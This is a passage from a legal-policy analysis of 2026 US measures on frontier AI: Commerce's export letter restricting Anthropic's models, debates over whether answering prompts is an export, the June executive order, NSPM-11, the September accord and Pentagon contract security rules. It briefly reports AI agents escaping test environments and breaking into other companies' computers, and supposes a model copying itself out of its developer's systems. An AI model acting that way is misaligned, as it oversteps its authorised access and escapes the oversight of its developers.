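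The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce has not published that assessment.

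The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer (a change of user or use within one foreign country) of either model, including any deemed export. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted news agency story based on a copy of the letter.

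Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and directs the Secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress clearly had letters of this kind in mind. But the power applies only to technology that the government has identified under subsection (a), which requires an interagency process and a public comment period.

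On 18 June, Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues, two Democrats and two Republicans in all, asked Lutnick what entitled Commerce to skip this process, if it had (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was needed, because is-informed letters follow a different path from licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't answer the objection about section 4817, where identifying the technology is a separate and earlier step. Commerce could argue that "interim" controls exist because identification takes time, but the statute applies them to technology already identified.

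The other provision, section 744.22 of the export regulations, has no such step. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported skill at cyberattack gives some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using the provision to require a licence worldwide for every foreign person, regardless of purpose. Commerce might have defended a ban on access from China on this ground, but it would have had more difficulty justifying a licence requirement for a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

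The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone because, as The Next Web (2026) reported, it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The order also covered foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that such a control could bar the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes at length. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that he had found appropriate safeguards in place, and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved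 the right to change the list of organisations at any time. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government was therefore using an export control to limit which US organisations could use Mythos 5, although export controls in principle don't cover sales between Americans.

Four days later, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models and said it would start restoring access the next day (announcement reproduced in Willison 2026). S&P Global later called this a partial reversal, but Anthropic's notice covered both models without exceptions. The restrictions had lasted eighteen days.

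Commerce never published the test that Fable and Mythos had failed. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two it might have used. Commerce could have asked whether a model gives an adversary something that other available models do not, which would cover few models. Or it could have asked only whether the model has a dangerous skill, which would cover nearly every frontier model. Anthropic's defence, that other models could do the same things, helps only under the narrower test. Hoefer thinks the broader one is easier for officials to apply, so government may gradually adopt it. Other developers could not tell from the letter whether they might receive one. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the hearing that BIS could restrict the models of developers that stayed outside the voluntary process in the June executive order. That warning makes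 their later cooperation look less than voluntary.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

If Anthropic gave a foreign engineer a copy of Fable 5's weights, that would probably count as releasing technology under the export rules. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, agrees that access to them is probably a release. But the rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Commerce's letter did not name the items for which Fable and Mythos were needed.

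Customers never receive the weights. They send prompts to a server, which runs the model and returns only the answer. Harvard Law Review argues that treating this exchange as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch", and it relies largely on BIS's own past statements. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that neither is "theoretical or potential access" to technology. BIS also issued advisory opinions on cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown interprets them to mean that remote use is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

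Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items covered by the export regulations. Opponents of the letter argue that the bill would be pointless if BIS already had this power. Unenacted bills are usually weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already has. This one is stronger evidence because BIS had itself read the law in much the same way. After *Loper Bright*, Commerce could not win in court simply by announcing a new reading.

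Commerce would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model, which picks up many of the original's abilities. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have done this with its models. The government could argue that giving access amounts to releasing the technology if it lets a competitor extract what the weights can do. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared this because a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though the report rested on one source and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

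The export regulations already address a similar risk in ordinary software, and they reach the opposite result. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which it runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source. Yet giving a foreign person in the United States object code is not a deemed export, although giving that person the source code is. Harvard Law Review questions why the bare possibility of distillation should count when the bare possibility of reverse engineering does not. The distillation argument is also too narrow for Commerce's purpose. It would support limits on bulk querying, or on accounts that behave like data collectors, but a single customer asking for help with a spreadsheet extracts almost nothing.

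Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some individual answers might themselves be technology. If a foreign user asks for working code to attack a power grid and gets it, the answer may be information needed to develop a controlled item, and the company has clearly handed it over. This is probably the government's strongest argument, because it doesn't require anyone to decide what access to a model is. But it justifies controlling only those answers, and the letter covered the models as a whole. To justify a ban on all foreign use this way, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such answers, which was in dispute.

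Anthropic also had a possible defence. According to Harvard Law Review, the exclusion for published software, which it describes as covering widely disseminated software, gave the company a "plausible out". Many people could buy access to Fable, but the exclusion covers technology that is public without restrictions on passing it on, and Anthropic keeps its weights secret. An open-weight model easily qualifies. Fable qualifies only if the service itself is the export, and a service that reveals no technology is probably not an export. Mythos, which has fewer users, has an even weaker case.

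Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology firm with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*), asking a judge to strike down the order and block its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said the order exceeded what both ECRA and the emergency-powers statute, IEEPA, allow. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from such controls.

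Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never ruled on whether answering a prompt is an export, or on whether Commerce could skip the identification process. Commerce's reading remains in place, though no court has approved it. If the department sends another letter and withdraws it as quickly, the next plaintiff may not get a ruling either.

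### Emergency powers as an alternative

The government might have avoided the argument about "release" by relying on IEEPA. Once a president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets him control dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. Executive Order 13873 had already declared such an emergency, over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. The Treasury Department already uses the act to stop US companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, which are remote services of roughly this kind.

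Harvard Law Review nonetheless calls IEEPA an "even shakier" basis than export law. Executive Order 13873 covers technology entering the country and asks agencies to determine which countries or persons are adversaries. Lutnick's letter covered technology leaving the country and applied to citizens of every country, including close allies. The Treasury's sanctions office also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. A president could fix the mismatch with Executive Order 13873 by signing a new order, but would then have to state publicly what the emergency was.

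The essay's remaining reason is the Berman Amendment, which forbids the president to use IEEPA to control "informational materials" such as publications and films. The essay is only partly right that the export regulations lack this limit, because section 4817, the ECRA provision in Lutnick's letter, bars the Secretary from using it to control technology described in the part of IEEPA that contains the amendment. Legion's argument about informational materials could therefore have caused problems for the government under either statute, at least where the government relied on section 4817. No court has settled whether a model's answers are informational materials.

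The tariff ruling in *Learning Resources* supports the essay's ranking. The Supreme Court did not question the ordinary use of the act, which is to stop Americans from doing business with particular foreigners. Blocking Russian or Chinese users from Fable 5 would be close to that use, so the ruling would be little obstacle. Blocking every foreign national would be a much newer use, and a challenger would cite the ruling to show that judges read the act's words strictly even in a declared emergency. The challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, though the majority split over it.

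IEEPA looks like an even weaker basis for requiring weight security inside the United States. When an American developer stores its own weights on its own servers, no foreign national has an obvious interest in them and there is no foreign transaction to block. If the word "regulate" in IEEPA does not cover a tax on foreign goods, a court is unlikely to find that it covers a requirement that an American developer rebuild its server rooms.

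### What export law can do inside a developer's own walls

Export law binds companies that have no contract with the government. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company and was fighting it in court, but the Commerce Department could still give it an order backed by the threat of prosecution.

The harder case is the hypothetical duty to bring domestic systems up to SL4, the RAND security level meant to stop most operations by leading state hacking groups. Commerce could not impose it directly. Section 4817 lets the Secretary control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, but under the regulations, giving technology to another American inside the United States is none of these. A developer could therefore keep its weights on a badly guarded server in Virginia, staffed entirely by Americans, and still comply with export law.

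Licences offer a way round this for developers that need them. Rozenshtein considers foreign researchers essential to the leading US companies, and if Commerce controlled weights again, those researchers would need licences to work on them. Commerce could then ask for better security in return. The regulations already offer firms abroad a similar bargain. These firms can share licensed US technology with employees from other countries, without a further licence, if they screen those employees, have them sign non-disclosure agreements, maintain a technology security plan and let BIS see their records. These conditions resemble the insider-threat measures in RAND's SL3. They would leave a good deal uncovered, though, including theft by American employees, who don't need licences, and by hackers.

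The easing on 26 June was also a bargain, since Lutnick waived the licence requirement after finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. The published parts of the correspondence don't show that those safeguards concerned theft. The dispute was about what users could make the models do, and Anthropic could have fixed that completely while leaving its weights vulnerable to theft.

A rule on encryption software comes nearer to a domestic security duty. It treats making certain encryption software available on a network that people abroad can reach as an export, unless the person doing so takes "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". For some products, these include checking the internet address of each foreign system that requests a copy. BIS could try to define the export of model weights in the same way, so that leaving them on a poorly protected, internet-connected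 server would be an unlicensed export. The developer would then have to secure the server or break the law. But the encryption rule deals with software offered for download, while a developer is trying to keep its weights private. A court would have to decide whether a file has been exported if its owner never offered it to anyone and nobody has taken it.

The government could also try to prosecute a developer after a theft. If foreign hackers copied controlled weights to a server abroad, the weights would have left the country without a licence. ECRA makes it unlawful to "permit" a prohibited act as well as to commit one, and a prosecutor might argue that a careless developer had permitted the export. But in ordinary English, failing to prevent a theft is not the same as permitting it, and ECRA's penalty section sets no security standard for developers to meet. The case would also need a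 licence requirement in force for those weights, and BIS has not enforced one since 2025. The fear of prosecution might persuade some companies to spend more on security, but any penalty would come after the weights had been stolen.

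## The June 2026 order and memorandum, and the September accord

Ten days before Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that requested cooperation from AI developers and contained no penalties. Three days after the order he signed a national security memorandum offering developers help, and in September a one-page accord with the heads of six companies. None of these documents requires a private company to protect its model weights. Critics argue that companies cannot safely refuse even the requests, because the government also controls export licences and contracts.

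### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

In his order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump claims authority from "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but names no particular statute that gives him power over developers. Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, invoked the Defense Production Act.

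The order grew out of an argument inside the administration. In April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that officials then considered requiring government approval of new AI systems, and that an earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. David Sacks reportedly raised objections with the president in person. Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May, telling reporters he disliked parts of the order and worried it would weaken the United States against China. The version he signed made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days at most.

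Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up the review, which works like this:

- The agencies develop a classified test of a model's advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that description.
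- A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The "covered" label imposes no duty on the developer. If the NSA decides that a model is covered and the developer does nothing, the order provides no penalty and no way to stop the release. The test is secret, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by asking.

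The 30 days come before a developer releases a model to trusted partners, though many news reports described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner. The order also doesn't specify when everyone else gets the model or whether the government's own access ends after 30 days. A developer that follows every step could therefore wait much longer than a month to sell its model to the public.

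Section 3(c) is the administration's main answer to anyone who calls this a licensing system. It bars anyone from reading section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An official therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but section 3(c) does not limit the powers agencies get from statutes, which section 5 expressly preserves. Commerce claimed to be using such a power when it restricted Anthropic's models ten days later. The order also ends with the usual clause denying anyone a right to enforce it, so a developer could not sue simply because an official had ignored section 3(c).

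The order has very little to do with the security of model weights. It never mentions them, and it mentions theft only in a policy statement about protecting American intellectual property from adversaries. The NSA tests what a model can do to other people's computers but not how well the developer protects the model, so a company could complete every step in the order while keeping its weights on an unprotected server.

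Section 3's only passage about security makes the government's access "subject to appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" requirements. The natural reading is that these requirements protect the developer's model while officials are using it, so they mostly restrict the government. These protections matter because an unreleased model is the most valuable thing a thief could take, and each additional person with access adds some risk. But they don't give the government a say in how the developer protects its own copy.

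Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That would include a thief who used an AI system to hack a developer and copy its weights. Here too, the legal duty falls on the thief and the prosecutor, and the section does not require the developer to strengthen its defences.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026)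 listed things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer that joins may still share a model with a foreign government.

Keeping the test secret is easy to defend, since publishing it would show hostile states what the NSA looks for, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify because companies have to decide whether to join. If the framework sets conditions on how developers store their weights, the public cannot know about them and companies outside the process cannot prepare for them.

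Some developers knew more about the rules than others. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House in the first week of August to clear up confusion about the rules, and that smaller developers were unhappy. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the government to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours established companies because the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

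The framework is still voluntary. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants to make such reviews mandatory, argued on 17 November that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### Section 4(c): help for "willing" companies

On 5 June, three days after signing the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. Section 4(c) is the part that matters most for private developers' security. It directs the secretaries of defence and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI technologies. The partnerships may include:

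- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint red-team exercises;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint research on security problems that companies cannot solve alone;
- better physical and cyber protection for data centres;
- technical support similar to what defence suppliers get.

Under section 4(c) of the memorandum, agencies "shall" develop partnerships with companies, but companies can choose whether to take part. The section lists only what a partnership "may" include, so an agency could comply by offering a single briefing. The law firm Crowell & Moring also reads the effort as voluntary.

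Developers would have trouble getting some of this help elsewhere. They can run ordinary background checks on the engineers who handle their weights, but they cannot search the government's intelligence files for those engineers' links to foreign spies. Former government hackers hired to test a developer's systems can't tell it what a foreign hacking group is planning this month. RAND expected developers to need this kind of help to reach SL5. However, the memorandum sets no security level that partners must reach, and like most such directives it depends on money that Congress has already provided.

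Section 4(c) names only one specific danger, "malicious distillation attacks". The memorandum never mentions theft of the weights themselves, though that plainly falls within the wider aim of securing advanced AI. A classified annex, due in early September, may go into more detail. Another part of the memorandum orders baseline AI security practices, but these are for the national security agencies themselves.

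The 120-day deadline for the partnerships passed on 3 October 2026. By early December, neither the White House nor the agencies appeared to have announced any partnerships under section 4(c). This is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because intelligence agencies often keep such work quiet and a company has good reason not to disclose that the NSA is helping it fix weaknesses. But without announcements, the public cannot judge whether the offer has made any model harder to steal.

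The clearest recent example of a developer giving something up for weight security came from Anthropic. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to better protect its weights and partly to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no security incident had caused the delay. No order required the delay, so it counts a little against the idea that competition always stops companies from making sacrifices for security, although one company's choice isn't evidence of what its rivals are doing.

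### The accord of 29 September

The accord came after a summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' computers. Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the four layers of control that each company promised to put in place:

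1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
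4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the internal teams and the auditors and receives their reports.

None of these four layers covers the theft of weights. "Cybersecurity" in the first layer refers to what a model might do to other people's systems, and is listed alongside biological and chemical dangers. An auditor could find that a company meets all four promises without asking who can copy its model files. The promise about unintended access comes closest, since it would cover a model that broke into its developer's own systems and copied itself out, but it would not cover a foreign hacker or a bribed employee who copied the model.

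This is a step back from the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023, which included a promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) notes that the accord closely echoes those commitments. The new accord is stronger on outside scrutiny. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known that pledges alone would not be enough and had therefore followed them with an executive order.

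Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies were "really going to be policing each other". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord has no legal force. The accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of checking compliance and creates no government certificate. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they should test.

The accord may be indirectly enforceable through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive the public, because a broken public promise can count as deception. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* considers this a strength of the accord, since the government would need no new regulation to punish a company that breaks its word. The argument works for auditors and board committees, which the companies promised, but they made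 no such promise about weight security. To bring a case over badly guarded weights, the FTC would need some other public claim by the company, such as a security policy on its website that it had not followed.

The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly and set standards, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns could raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The accord doesn't appear to be one of the agreements that section 708 of the Defense Production Act shields from antitrust claims.

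Amodei welcomed the accord but, InfoCom reports, argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. When one company secures its model weights poorly, the harm depends on how capable its model is. A thief who steals the best model gets nearly everything worth taking, however well the other five companies protect theirs.

### The Super Intelligence Force

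On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that takes its name from the term he now prefers for AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They are to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had no visible role, although it is the civilian agency that helps private companies defend their networks.

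The task force has no power of its own over companies, but its members do through the agencies they run. In October it warned developers that they would face unspecified consequences if they did not report and fix security incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a White House meeting on 12 November at which task force officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, so that companies would be more willing to report serious ones. Clayton said that more companies might join the accord and that he was working with its signatories on common standards.

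Reporting matters for weight security because a government that never hears about a theft cannot warn other developers or look for the thief. In October the task force told companies they were obliged to report, although no federal statute specific to AI creates such an obligation. By November it was offering leniency in exchange for the same information, which shows how little it could compel. Companies could reasonably question the value of that offer, since it was made as a recommendation to agencies and covers only a year.

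### Whether the companies really consent

The first real test of voluntary cooperation came on 26 June, two weeks after the export letter to Anthropic. OpenAI had planned to launch its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to what it called "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" on social media and said the company was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch".

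Adam Conner collects these statements in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that the June order, the export letter, the OpenAI request and the secret framework add up to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only", even though none of them creates one alone. In his view, Commerce showed the industry what it could do to a company it was unhappy with, and OpenAI took note. He worries that a president could abuse such a system in secret, for example by letting one political party but not the other use a powerful new model before an election, or by holding back one company's model while a rival in which the president's family had invested went ahead. Conner made a similar case in Lawfare in October, so the two articles are one person's argument.

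He accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He demands that Congress write this power into law, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

The timing supports him, because the agencies still had five weeks left to finish the framework when the government asked OpenAI to limit its launch. OpenAI was therefore responding to a direct request from officials, with no finished procedure to join or decline. The request had the effect of the order's trusted-partner stage, but it ended with the government clearing the public release, a step the order does not contain.

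Conner's account of OpenAI's motives is weaker. He calls it "certain" that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment, and it probably had, but neither OpenAI nor Altman gave that as the reason for agreeing. OpenAI also had other reasons to agree. It had called the June order an important step, as Anthropic and Google also did according to Fortune (2026), and its executives were telling reporters that they wanted evaluations of advanced models to become mandatory. It might therefore have agreed to a short delay without any threat. Altman's "bad news" shows that OpenAI would rather have launched on time, but not what it thought would happen if it refused.

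Section 3(c) of the order disclaims licensing, and Conner calls the export letter "a stark contradiction" of that promise. He is wrong legally, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises and Commerce relied on a statute. He has a better case about how companies would understand the letter. Within two weeks of reading a promise of no preclearance, a developer saw the government take a rival's two best models off the market, and the legal distinction would not have been much comfort.

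Just Security argues instead that the companies cooperate because they benefit from it. Its essay agrees that the order could not have created a mandatory system, because it invokes no statute and the courts would quickly have blocked one. But leading developers have borrowed billions of dollars against their position and want protection from competitors. Working with the White House lets them help write the rules, appear responsible and help choose which organisations get new models first. The order names developers, and no other group, as the government's partners in designing the framework. On this account the companies' consent is genuine, and the losers are smaller developers and the public, who have no part in the deal.

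Events since June fit this explanation fairly well. The largest companies discussed the framework at the White House, while open-source developers had mostly not seen it. But the explanation is incomplete. Meta is one of the largest companies in the industry, yet *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House was still urging it to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others had done. Officials would not have needed to press if the benefits were obvious to every big developer. Both motives probably played a part, in proportions that differ from company to company.

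### What a company loses by declining

A developer that declines all three requests legally loses nothing it already had. The government cannot fine it for withholding an unreleased model from the NSA, declining help under section 4(c) or not signing the accord. If an agency punished a refusal and cited the June order as its authority, the company could sue the officials and would probably win. Winning would be harder if the agency acted under a statute and gave another reason, because the company would have to show that the statute did not authorize the action or that the stated reason was false. As Legion LegalTech found, the government can also lift a restriction before a judge rules on it.

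A company that signs the accord may take on more legal risk than one that stays out, because it makes public promises that the FTC might enforce, and its meetings with competitors might raise antitrust concerns.

The practical losses are larger. A developer outside the framework won't know whether the NSA would consider its next model dangerous until it has spent the money to build it, and it has no say in choosing the trusted partners. Kessler has also warned that Commerce could restrict the models of companies that stayed out. The two cases in June give a rough idea of the consequences. OpenAI agreed to the government's request and had twelve days of limited release. Anthropic, which by Sacks's disputed account had refused to fix or withdraw its model, had eighteen days of restrictions on two models. Two cases are too few to generalize from, but other companies' lawyers will have compared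 them.

The threat of an export letter matters most to developers with many foreign customers and foreign engineers. It matters much less to those that have already published their weights, because the export regulations generally don't cover published technology. Companies that sell to the armed forces could also lose their contracts, since NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Turning down an offer of security help does not seem to be grounds for this.

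Most of these choices make little difference to the security of the model weights. A developer could give the NSA early access to every model and sign the accord, yet guard its weights less well than a developer that refused both. Section 4(c) is the exception. A company that declines it loses the chance to get staff vetting and intelligence about attackers that it cannot buy elsewhere, though accepting gives it no right to demand either.

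## Contract terms and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer can turn down every request in the June order and still owe the government detailed security duties under a federal contract it signed. In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, also tested what it could do to a developer that refused one of its terms, when Anthropic rejected a term on how the military could use its Claude models. The same legal limits would apply to a term on security.

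### Which systems the contract rules cover

The main security rules for federal suppliers exist to protect the government's information, so they apply to the parts of a company that handle it.

| Rule | When it applies | What the company must protect | Does it cover commercial weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding clauses, including NIST SP 800-171 for defence suppliers | The contract gives the company sensitive but unclassified government information | The company's own systems that store or handle that information | Only if the weights sit on those systems |
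| Cloud authorisation, through FedRAMP and the Pentagon's "impact levels" | An agency uses the company's product as a cloud service | The particular service that officials have assessed | Only the copy that runs inside that service |
| Facility clearance | The company needs classified information to do the work | Classified information, wherever the company handles it | No, unless the weights themselves are classified |

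By mid-2025 Anthropic had passed some of the hardest of these checks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 officials also authorised Claude for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest cloud approvals for unclassified work. These approvals meant that officials trusted Anthropic with government information, but they did not set a security level for the machines on which it trained its next commercial model.

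A facility clearance comes closest to covering a whole company. Investigators look at who owns the company and whether foreigners can influence it, senior managers need clearances of their own, and the company must run an insider threat programme. A developer may extend that programme to the engineers who handle the weights of its commercial models, but the rules don't require it to.

A president could not easily close the gap by classifying the weights. The standing executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers do not normally qualify.

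The duty to report break-ins is also limited to the systems and information a contract covers. Defence suppliers must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about a cyber incident that affects them. If hackers copied a commercial model from a separate network, the reporting clause would not normally require the developer to tell anyone.

Once the government has its own copy, the developer may have little control over that copy's security. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a copy of its model after delivering it to the Pentagon or a main contractor, according to evidence that the government did not rebut. The Pentagon and its cloud providers have to guard that copy of the weights.

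### The security framework in the 2026 defence act

Congress has asked for security rules written specifically for AI. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, is titled "Physical and cybersecurity procurement requirements for artificial intelligence systems" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*). It requires the defence secretary to "develop a framework for the implementation of cybersecurity and physical security standards", as quoted in Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). The section applies to AI that the Pentagon acquires, which it defines to include model weights. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to write its own AI security policy.

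Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* calls the framework "an important first". The title compares it to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a Pentagon programme that checks whether suppliers meet the security rules in their contracts. The framework would also reach developers through contracts. On its own it binds only the department, and a developer takes on a duty when it signs a contract that includes the framework, either directly or through procurement rules. The section also requires officials to weigh costs against benefits and tailor the requirements, so the Pentagon could not demand SL5, RAND's highest security level, from every chatbot supplier.

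The definition leaves open how far the framework could reach. If the military and commercial versions of a model share weights, a government lawyer could argue that the framework covers those weights wherever the developer keeps them, because an enemy could study a stolen commercial copy to find weaknesses in the military version. The developer would reply that the framework exists to reduce risks to the Defense Department, and that requiring it to secure its whole business goes further than that. The government's argument is reasonable for shared weights but fails for a model that the Pentagon has not bought.

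Because Congress passed Section 1513, it has one legal advantage over a presidential order. A security clause based on the section would start in Jackson's strongest category of presidential power.

Any follow-up would probably come in the fiscal 2027 act, which Congress had not finished as of mid-November 2026. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to use that year's legislation. Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, wants Congress to write the main elements of NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, into law and fund independent testing of models. His proposals would not require companies to protect weights that they do not supply to the government.

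### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms of use allowed some offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control.

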